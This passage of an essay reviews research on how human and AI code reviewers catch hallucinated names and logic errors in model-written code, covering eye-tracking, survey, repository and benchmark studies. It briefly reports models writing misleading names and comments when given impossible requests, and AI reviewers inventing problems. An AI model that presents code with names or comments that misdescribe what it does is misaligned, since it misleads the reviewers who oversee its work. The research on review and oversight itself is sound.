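Programmers write exception handlers like this so that one bad reading won't stop the whole program. But the handler also catches the `AttributeError` from `maen` or `trailing_mean`, so the program carries on without an average, and the error looks to the user like missing data.

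Running the code does not protect against an invented package name that an attacker has registered, because installing the package does the damage.

An error that is easy to discover can still be harmful. The expected harm of an error is the probability that it reaches users multiplied by the damage it then does, and Willison's argument is about the probability. A crash can do more damage than a wrong number. If `recent_mean` feeds an alarm, a bad name in a rare branch could disable the alarm, while `median` might only delay it. His ranking is probably still right for most code, since the first test will expose a bad name in a line that runs often, whereas a logic error in the same line may go unnoticed for years.

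### What a reviewer has to notice

A reviewer who only reads the code needs different knowledge for each error.

| What the last line uses | What might look wrong to a reader | What settles the question |
|---|---|---|
| `statistics.maen` | the spelling | the library's list of functions |
| `statistics.trailing_mean` | an unfamiliar function | the library's list of functions |
| `math.mean` | the module, to someone who knows both | the library's list of functions |
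| `statistics.median` | only a mismatch with the request | the request |
| `values[:n]` | only a mismatch with the request | the request and the order of the readings |

This suggests that people should find `maen` fastest, although readers can overlook swapped letters in a familiar word. `trailing_mean` is harder to catch because it is spelled correctly and describes exactly what the user wanted. Reviewers who don't know the `statistics` module by heart have to look it up, which they will do only if they have some doubt. The logic errors are harder still, because nothing in the code is wrong in itself.

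Experiments that test this ordering are hard to find, and there may be none that compare how often, or how fast, people find misspelled names, invented names and logic errors. *Decoding Logic Errors* (2023) has a suitable design for part of the question. Students and language models looked for errors in short programs, each with a correct version and three faulty ones. The faults were a wrong operator, a wrong expression and an access beyond the end of a list, so the study compares kinds of logic error but doesn't cover bad names. The instructions warned that the code might be correct, and on the correct version only a blank answer or a statement that there were no bugs counted as right. Including correct code matters because a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

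The difficulty ratings that Tambon and colleagues collected fit the ordering in the table. But the ratings partly reflect warnings in code editors, which reviewers usually don't see when they read a pull request in a web browser.

### Names that mislead

A name can mislead a reviewer even when it resolves. Suppose the model defines the missing function itself:

```python
def trailing_mean(values, n):
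    return statistics.mean(values[:n])
```

Judging by its name, `trailing_mean` should return the mean of the last readings, but it returns the mean of the first. The code still passes every check on names. If a pull request contains a call such as `trailing_mean(readings, 3)` but not the function's definition, the reviewer has good reason to think the call is right.

Good naming therefore helps reviewers only if the names accurately describe what the code does. Willison warns that model-written code usually looks excellent, with good variable names, convincing comments and a logical structure, and that this can give reviewers a false sense of security. This is his opinion as a programmer, and he gives no data for it. Dasu and colleagues collected models' responses to impossible requests. These responses show that models do write misleading names and comments, but they don't show how often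 people believe them.

The names in a program can also help a reviewer catch an error. A reviewer who notices that a function called `trailing_mean` takes `values[:n]` can see that the name and the code contradict each other, even without seeing the user's request. If the function were called `f`, the same slice would look unremarkable. But a descriptive name hides the error from reviewers who read only the call, because it makes the call look correct.

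### How an AI label changes reading

Reviewers may read more carefully if they know a model wrote the code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this with an eye tracker in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. In the study, 32 practitioners from 20 organizations reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before modern coding assistants existed, but the researchers labeled some segments as the work of a fictional AI tool, with a date and the supposed prompt. Each segment carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference in reading came from the label.

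The eye tracker recorded fixations, in which the eye rests on one point for more than 200 milliseconds, and saccades, the jumps between them. Participants spent more time fixating on labelled code. The increase was about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line segment and about 5 seconds, or a third, for a more typical six-line segment. Very short segments showed no meaningful difference. The average length of the saccades didn't change.

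The researchers treat short jumps as a sign of close, line-by-line reading, and conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly. That conclusion depends heavily on the measure, because someone who reads a function line by line twice makes jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once. The extra time could have gone into checking the logic, and Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code also found more bugs.

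Their experiment can't show whether the extra seconds were useful, because they didn't measure whether anyone found the faults. They had planted faults in every file, including wrong variables, expressions and function calls, all in syntactically valid code, and had given some functions bad names. They could have scored the participants' comments against these faults to find out whether the extra time helped.

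In the interviews, twenty participants said they applied the same criteria to all code, and twelve said they changed them. Those who trusted AI more expected few logic errors from it and looked for poor style and inconsistency instead. Those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. One developer in the second group thought that tests and automatic style checks catch the errors people make, while AI code might pass both and still be logically wrong. If a model's remaining errors are mostly logical, the more trusting reviewers were not looking for the most common kind.

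Fourteen participants also used the prompt in the label. Some read it first as a description of the code. Others went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched, and this comparison exposes `median` or `values[:n]`. Pull requests often leave out the original prompt, so a reviewer has to rely on the author's description, which a model may also have written. A model's description can contain the same misreading of the request as its code.

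In an earlier experiment, Tang and colleagues (2024) had 28 people validate and repair code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants who knew a model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. This is the best sign that the extra attention can help, but the participants had to make the code work, which gives more feedback than reading it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that they could not reliably recognize model-written code without being told, so reviewers may need a label to know when to take more care.

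A label applies to a whole block of code. Highlighting could draw attention to the single word most likely to be wrong, but the tool has to choose that word, either by using the model's probabilities or by predicting which tokens a programmer will need to edit. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites a study of highlighting in AI code completions titled *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. In the running example, `maen` would probably stand out under either method. `median` is a common function that fits the line, so a model could give it a high probability, and highlighting it would require a predictor that takes the request into account. Highlighting some words may also make people read the others less carefully.

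### Whether the label changes the verdict

Two larger experiments measured reviewers' judgments instead of their eye movements, and neither found that an AI label made much difference.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code. One contained four planted bugs, two contained two each and one contained none. The researchers randomly varied whether each reviewer was told that the author had used AI and whether the author was described as a junior or a very senior engineer. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they wrote.

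Reviewers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior engineer, but they didn't write more comments on it. A cue about the author can apparently change how people rate code without changing how much they object to.

The result doesn't prove that labels never matter. Almost all participants (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves, and Butler and colleagues cite a study at a Chinese technology company in which only reviewers who hadn't adopted AI penalized its use. Participants may also have missed the disclosure, which was part of the commit message. At least some noticed it, since written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews with the disclosure and 7 of 236 without it.

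The number of comments is also a poor measure of how many bugs people found. At first, commenting was optional, and some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs. The researchers then required at least one comment, but participants could meet this requirement without writing a useful one.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring detection. In the study, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision, which was sometimes incorrect. According to a summary by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, labelling a revision as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity made developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions.

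The complexity of the surrounding code matters more for logic errors than for bad names. A reviewer can check whether `maen` exists without following the rest of the function, but to see that `values[:n]` is wrong, they have to work out what order the readings are in at that line. In a long function that sorts, filters and merges lists, this could take several minutes.

### What reviewers say about trust

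*Plausible Is Not Enough* is mainly a survey of how reviewers treat pull requests written by people and by AI. Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about both kinds. Of these practitioners, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

| What respondents reported | Pull requests by people | Pull requests by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
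| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Their own reasoning through critical cases is what convinces them to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership makes them stop and ask for more information | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents also said they were less likely to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-written changes, and more likely to run the code or rewrite part of the logic themselves to check it. If they do, this is a sensible response to the errors that remain after testing. Working through a case such as n = 3 by hand would expose the error in `median`, while high coverage shows only that some test ran the line.

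But these are questionnaire answers, and nobody observed the reviews. When people answer the same question about human work and then AI work, they may feel they should give different answers, although the questionnaire let them report no difference. Some invitations went to developers who had posted review comments in projects with AI-written pull requests. People who write comments are probably more careful reviewers than those who approve without commenting.

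Many participants in the eye-tracking experiment said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. The recordings showed that they spent longer on it, but gave no sign of closer line-by-line reading.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), by the same researchers, covers the burden of review. Its sample also consists of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, so the two papers probably report different parts of one survey and shouldn't count as independent evidence. Respondents said they didn't reject pull requests just because AI had written them. They were willing to spend time on one if it was limited in scope and came with an explanation of its purpose and evidence beyond the automatic tests. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code later.

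Rahman, Alam and colleagues call the extra work for reviewers when these things are missing "reviewability debt". Even correct code can take a lot of work to accept. A model can produce a pull request in minutes, but someone still has to find out why each part is there. Reviewers can often ask a human author, but if nobody who submitted the code understands it, they have to reconstruct the reasoning themselves. They need to check that reasoning to find logic errors.

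### What happens as the volume grows

Records from real projects show what reviewers did, but not how carefully they read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Partway through, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. By the end, pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests.

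The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments per month, but these covered a much smaller part of the code, and the reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled.

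The fall in comments doesn't prove that more errors got through, because reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing that needed a comment. He and colleagues looked for signs of missed errors. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

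As the researchers say, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weak evidence about logic errors. They couldn't tell whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change, and they counted only fixes by the same author. Two weeks may also be too short for logic errors to surface. If `mean` were mistyped as `maen` in a line that runs often, the code would fail within minutes, but if it were replaced with `median`, the code could return plausible averages for months. Many of the simple bugs that Codex reproduced had gone unfixed for hundreds of commits.

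One figure from the company points the other way. He and colleagues estimate that, at the usage level of April 2026, AI raised the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. The data don't show whether developers were using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones.

Human comments have also become less frequent in open-source projects. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined pull requests from 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. In early 2024, their baseline period, they could detect no AI-written pull requests. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of the baseline for pull requests with signs of AI use and 46% for the others. These figures exclude accounts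 that submit changes in bulk, where human comments were even rarer.

The researchers interpret the decline as a sign of reduced attention, but much of it may reflect the increase in code. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024, or nearly three times as much. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on three times as many lines, the rate would have fallen to about a third. The figures are therefore compatible with reviewers working as hard as before but being unable to keep up. Model-written code may also need fewer comments on matters such as formatting. The decline among pull requests without signs of AI use doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because the researchers could identify only AI use that left a trace.

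The repository studies disagree on whether reviewers are becoming less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their inline comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same projects over the same period, which makes a general loosening of standards unlikely. The paper attributes the change to reviewers getting used to agents' work and no longer inspecting it closely. They may instead have learned which changes were safe to approve. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how many of the approved changes were wrong.

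*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of accepted agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen toward 14%, about the same as for human-written ones. But the result depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agent-written pull requests go unreviewed less often than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but more often if the developer counts as the author.

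That choice matters for logic errors. The developer who wrote the request knows what it was supposed to mean, so they are well placed to notice that the code takes the first readings instead of the last. But if they left the request ambiguous, they are likely to read the code with their intended meaning in mind. A second reviewer is more likely to ask which "average" the user wanted.

### Do visible typos make reviewers warier?

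A reviewer who finds `statistics.maen` might reasonably check the rest of the file more carefully. Willison often meets developers who reacted more strongly, losing confidence in using models for code at all after coming across one invented method. He thinks they are overreacting to a small obstacle, but their reaction suggests that visible errors affect trust. This evidence is anecdotal, and it concerns trust in a tool, not whether people found more bugs in the same file.

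More suspicion would be justified if errors tend to occur together, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, most programs still failed their tests after feedback had removed a bad name. But the problems were hard, so many programs without a bad name would have failed too. To show that a bad name is a warning sign, researchers would need to compare this failure rate with that of programs that compiled the first time on the same problems.

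If bad names are a warning sign, automatic repair removes it. When an agent corrects `maen` before submitting the code, the reviewer sees a file with no bad names, but any misread request or missed corner case is still there. The reviewer can't tell that the first version crashed. Showing a record of failed attempts beside the pull request would preserve that information, though reviewers with twice as many pull requests to read may not look at it.

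There is only indirect evidence on whether clean code makes reviewers less careful. One game developer in the eye-tracking experiment said that oddly complex code looks suspicious if AI wrote it, whereas a human author probably had a reason for it. By that logic, a tidy function such as `recent_mean` with `values[:n]` would attract little attention. But developers in the experiment by Singh and colleagues accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, so simplicity seems to help people find errors. Clean code may both give reviewers less reason to look for an error and make the error easier to see if they do look.

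An experiment could test whether visible typos make reviewers more careful or only more suspicious, using four versions of the same file. Two would contain a logic error such as `values[:n]`, two would not, and one version in each pair would also have an obvious misspelling in an unrelated line. If reviewers find the logic error more often when the misspelling is present, visible typos make them more careful. If they also report more nonexistent errors in the version whose logic is correct, they have only become more suspicious. If each person reviewed one file, the experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of reviewers who find the error.

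## How well do AI reviewers catch these errors?

AI reviewers have taken over some of the checking where programmers submit more code than their colleagues can read. Some are single models that accept or reject a piece of code. Others are agents that explore the project and comment on a pull request. Researchers have mostly tested single models on bad names and agents on bugs from real projects, many of which are logic errors.

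### Names planted on purpose

*DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from real files in public GitHub projects. Each item has a gap, usually a line or two long, and two ways to fill it. The correct completion is the programmer's original code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the hallucinated one by changing a single element of that code, such as a method name.

Four models then judged both versions. The researchers kept an item only if at least one model accepted the hallucinated version or at least two rejected the correct one. Next, they ran both versions in isolated containers. The correct version had to run without errors, and the hallucinated one had to fail with the error expected for its class. Finally, three experts removed 6 of the 1,957 remaining items and edited the hallucinated version in 207. The finished benchmark has 1,951 items in seven languages.

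Running the code proves that it fails, but not that the name is invented. In one published example, Claude replaced the method `route` with `endpoint`, and the resulting error was that `endpoint()` doesn't accept one of the arguments, so a method called `endpoint` must exist. Another example also misuses a real name, importing from `Pillow`, the install name, instead of `PIL`. The benchmark probably contains few misspellings, because its instructions asked for plausible names, so it can't be used to measure how often a model would overlook a typo like `maen`.

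The researchers had eight models judge each item twice, once with the correct completion and once with the hallucinated one. A model succeeded on an item only if it accepted the correct version and rejected the hallucinated one, so a model that rejected everything would score zero. The table shows the success rates of the two best judges and the worst.

| Class | Expected error | Items | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-4o-mini |
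|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined variable | `NameError` | 577 | 98.1% | 96.2% | 58.0% |
| Method | `AttributeError` | 461 | 94.6% | 92.7% | 54.6% |
| Parameter | `TypeError` | 435 | 91.1% | 87.2% | 46.1% |
| Import | `ImportError` | 478 | 83.4% | 75.4% | 48.7% |
| All | | 1,951 | 92.1% | 88.2% | 52.3% |

All eight judges did best on undefined variables, which a model can check by looking for a definition in the file. It can reject a bad import only if it knows which packages exist. Erfanian and colleagues say imports were the hardest class for every judge, but in their results this was true for only five.

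The scores probably understate how well these models detect planted names in general, because the researchers filtered out the easy items. GPT-5.2-Codex was one of the four models used for filtering, which puts it at a disadvantage against Claude. The judges had to rely on memory. Every hallucinated version fails when it runs, so a compiler or a lookup would catch most of these errors more reliably.

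### The same judges, far more easily fooled

In June 2026, a month after Delulu, the same team published *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026), in which three OpenAI models planted errors of the same four classes. Three smaller OpenAI models then judged about 100,000 of the resulting completions without being told that they contained errors. On average, a judge accepted 78% of the completions as correct, and 93% of those with bad imports. All three judges accepted 57% of the completions. On Delulu, the same judges had accepted only 15% to 28% of the hallucinated completions.

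One likely reason for the difference is that nobody ran the completions in the second test, so some may have been valid code. Another is that Delulu includes only files that work on their own, which were about 5% of those the team collected. An ordinary file often uses code from elsewhere in its project. A judge that sees only one file has no way to distinguish an invented method from one defined in another file, so accepting an unfamiliar method may be sensible. The 78% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a reviewer with access to the whole project would miss a bad name.

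### Planted errors and natural ones

Models rarely make the particular errors that Claude planted. When 11 open models filled Delulu's gaps themselves, between 0.7% and 2.0% of their completions were closer to the planted version than to the correct one. The strongest model's rate was 1.0%, although it failed on 15.5% of the distinct gaps. Its errors may still have been of the same kind as the planted ones, because a line with a different invented method name could resemble the correct code more than the planted version.

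A training experiment in the June study gives another hint. The team trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 100,000 correct completions, which raised its exact matches on Delulu from 42.9% to 61.7%. A method that also used the planted errors, as examples to avoid, reached 62.4%. If the planted errors had closely matched the model's own, the extra examples would probably have helped more. (A second method that used both did much worse, largely because the model kept writing past the end of the gap.)

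Natural errors may also be harder for a model to detect. Claude was asked for a "random, invented method name", but many natural errors in package names are confusions that several models share, so a reviewing model may have learned them too.

### Bugs in real pull requests

A review agent has a harder task than Delulu's judges, because nobody shows it which line to check. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested agents on CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks based on bugs in open-source projects. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the project merged the change. In the other half, somebody reported the bug later, and the researchers traced it back to the pull request that introduced it.

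The agent receives the proposed change, its description and the project as it was at the time. It writes a list of comments, most serious first. Three models then decide by majority vote whether any comment describes the known bug. Their verdicts agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 40 reviews (kappa 0.89).

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those found afterwards, counting only its first five comments. Its first comment alone caught 48.3% and 36.2%, respectively. With five comments, the average of the two rates rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5 in five months, so newer models probably catch more.

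Across six frontier models, AI reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but they correctly described the bug in only 56.2%. They ran code in about 8% of their steps, although running it is often the easiest way to confirm a suspected bug. The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the changed lines.

On 800 further tasks from two large private projects, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, but Yang and colleagues calculate that this explains only a fifth of the drop. Models could have seen the public projects, including the later fixes, in their training data, which may explain some of the rest.

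### Why found bugs can't reveal missed ones

CRBugBench can't show which bugs people miss, because people found every bug in it. An agent that reports a bug nobody has noticed gets no credit.

Yang and colleagues write that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. Both figures follow from how they built the benchmark. Half of the 1,000 bugs came from human review comments, so human reviewers score 100% on that half, and they score 0% on the other. The agent catches 64.2% of the other half, which brings the combined average to 82.1%. If 900 of the bugs had come from review comments, people alone would have scored 90%.

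The comparison by kind of bug has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were better than agents at catching code that is hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs. Users are much more likely to report a crash than a badly organized function, so severe bugs tend to fall in the half that counts as missed by people. A fair comparison would need bugs that the researchers knew about independently, such as ones they planted.

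### Which defects agents find

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini on 174 bugs that had got past review in open-source Python projects, and breaks down the results by type of defect. The agents found between 18% and 33% of the bugs, depending on the model and the method. Both models are older than Claude Opus 5, and they saw only the changed lines and the description.

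The agents caught structural bugs (faulty logic, calculations or control flow) and bugs in how components interact at a higher rate than bugs overall. They found none of the memory errors. When bugs were grouped by effect, the agents were best at finding those that make a program slow or unreliable, and worse at finding those that make it hard to use or make it do the wrong thing. They also found a larger share of the severe bugs than of the minor ones.

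Averaging the wrong readings is a bug that makes a program do the wrong thing, so this result is a bad sign for catching the `median` and `values[:n]` errors. The evidence is weak, however, because structural bugs make up 79.9% of the set, which leaves only 35 bugs of all other types.

### When the code doesn't reveal the rule

Suppose some users store their sensor readings oldest first and others newest first. The line `statistics.mean(values[:n])` is wrong for the first group and right for the second. A reviewer who sees only the code has to give both groups the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. If a share q of users stores the newest readings first, such a reviewer can't have an error rate below the smaller of q and 1 − q. A better model can judge more accurately which order is more common, but it can't find out which one this user chose. The name `recent_mean` shows that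 the user wants recent readings, but not where they are in the list.

Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments on AI code review in March 2026. Each used five Python functions containing one planted bug each, and each reviewer examined every function five times without a specification. In the first, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step too early, and Claude found all of them every time.

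In the second, the code broke the conventions of a particular industry. Claude found three of the bugs in all five runs and a fourth in four of them. The three it always found had visible clues in the code, such as a fixed year of 365 days, which looks suspicious in any program. It never found the last bug, a function that estimated interest rates by linear interpolation where bond markets use logarithms. That code was consistent and well written. Claude questioned whether the inputs were sorted, then declared the function correct.

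The third experiment compared reviewers from different companies. The table shows how many of the five reviews found each bug.

| What the code gets wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, swapped | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
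| Medical code not allowed as a main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all five reviews, Claude missed the error in the fuel reserves and wrongly stated that the swapped values were the official rule.

Small hints in the code can change whether an AI reviewer finds a bug. Amazon Q found the gas bug every time until Zietsman removed an unused import that pointed to it. In the second experiment, Zietsman discarded the first attempt because comments in the code stated the correct rules, which gave the reviewer a specification it was not meant to have.

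These 15 functions can't show how often the problem occurs, because Zietsman chose them to demonstrate it. Tests written in advance caught every bug, but Zietsman wrote them knowing what the bugs were. Tests in a real project would cover only the rules somebody had thought to write down.

A written statement of the intended behaviour doesn't help a reviewer who takes it as proof that the code works. In one CRBugBench task from the browser-testing tool Selenium, a comment and the pull request's description both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, and every model approved it.

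### Invented problems and false alarms

AI reviewers also report problems that don't exist. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a change that made a program fetch a user's record without waiting for the result. The AI reviewer warned of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a program's input, although the change neither contained nor altered a database query.

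In a study of 143 comments that three models wrote on pull requests at the software company Atlassian, human annotators judged that 32 (22%) made at least one claim that the changed lines didn't support. The 22% isn't the share of comments that were false, because it would also include true remarks about code in other files, and many real bugs depend on other files.

The team's best detector of such comments, a prompt for Gemini 3, reached a precision and a recall of 0.85 against the annotators' labels. Its value to developers is less clear. Of 557 comments that developers had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, 66% had a thumbs up. Among the comments that the detector would have kept, the share was barely higher, at 67% to 72% depending on the version. Every version would also have removed at least 35% of the comments that developers liked. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues call this good alignment,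 which seems to overstate the result.

Even a very accurate reviewer can produce many false alarms if errors are rare. Claude 4.5 Opus rejected 93.8% of Delulu's hallucinated completions and only 1.8% of the correct ones, but half of the completions in that test were hallucinated. If only 2% of 10,000 completions were hallucinated, a reviewer with the same rates would catch about 188 of the 200 hallucinated ones and reject about 176 of the 9,800 correct ones. Nearly half of its warnings would be false, although ordinary code may trigger fewer false alarms than Delulu's difficult items.

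Asking an agent to search harder can make its reviews noisier. When Pereira and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to look again for bugs it had missed, it found 57 of the 174 bugs instead of 47, but the ratio of useful comments to noise fell from 5.11 to 1.95. Another model decided which comments were noise. Their formulas imply about 380 noise comments instead of about 215, or about 16 more for each additional bug found.

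Someone has to check whether each AI review comment is right. Yang and colleagues summarize a controlled experiment in which AI reviews drew expert developers' attention to more low-severity issues, but didn't help them find more high-severity ones or save time. They also cite *Automated Code Review in Practice* (2025), which covers 4,335 pull requests at a company. Developers there acted on many of the automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

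### Does a reviewer share the author's errors?

Teams often use one AI product both to write code and to review it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 208,145 AI-written pull requests reviewed by the product that wrote them, and 45,269 reviewed by a different product, in public GitHub data up to April 2026. The study didn't measure how many errors the reviewers missed. One product may also use different model families to write and review code, since it can run models from several companies.

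Models from one family can be expected to share errors because they learn from similar text. A model that has learned the wrong fuel reserve for jets may write it into a program and then approve it. Zietsman cites work by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), who found that models choosing among candidate programs by consensus tend to settle on the same plausible wrong answers. In the study by Spracklen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo was slightly worse at recognizing its own invented package names, which is very weak evidence of shared errors.

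Other results don't divide by model family. In Zietsman's third experiment, Claude and Codex missed the same two bugs, although they come from different companies. Amazon Q, which is built on a Claude model, missed the ship's number that Claude found every time. On Delulu, another Claude model was the best judge of the names that Claude had planted.

These comparisons don't settle the question because they test planted bugs rather than the author's own mistakes. A model that writes a wrong name on request may be able to identify it as wrong. In the June study, OpenAI models both planted and judged the errors. Shared blind spots could explain the high acceptance rate, but so could unverified errors and missing project files.

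Yang and colleagues tested whether pooling reviews from different models catches more bugs than pooling reviews from one model. Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol together caught 68.0% of the bugs found before merging and 53.6% of those found later. One review each from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 together caught 66.8% and 52.8%. If repeated reviews by one model missed mostly the same bugs, the mixture should have caught more. But the test compares reviewers with each other, not with the code's author, and many of the pull requests date from before AI agents wrote code.

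A direct test of whether reviewers share blind spots with models from their own family would collect errors that two model families had made unprompted, then have a reviewer from each family check both sets. If they do, each reviewer should do relatively worse on its own family's code, even if one is stronger overall. A reviewer from another family would still miss violations of a rule that neither has learned, such as the medical code rule that all four of Zietsman's reviewers missed every time.
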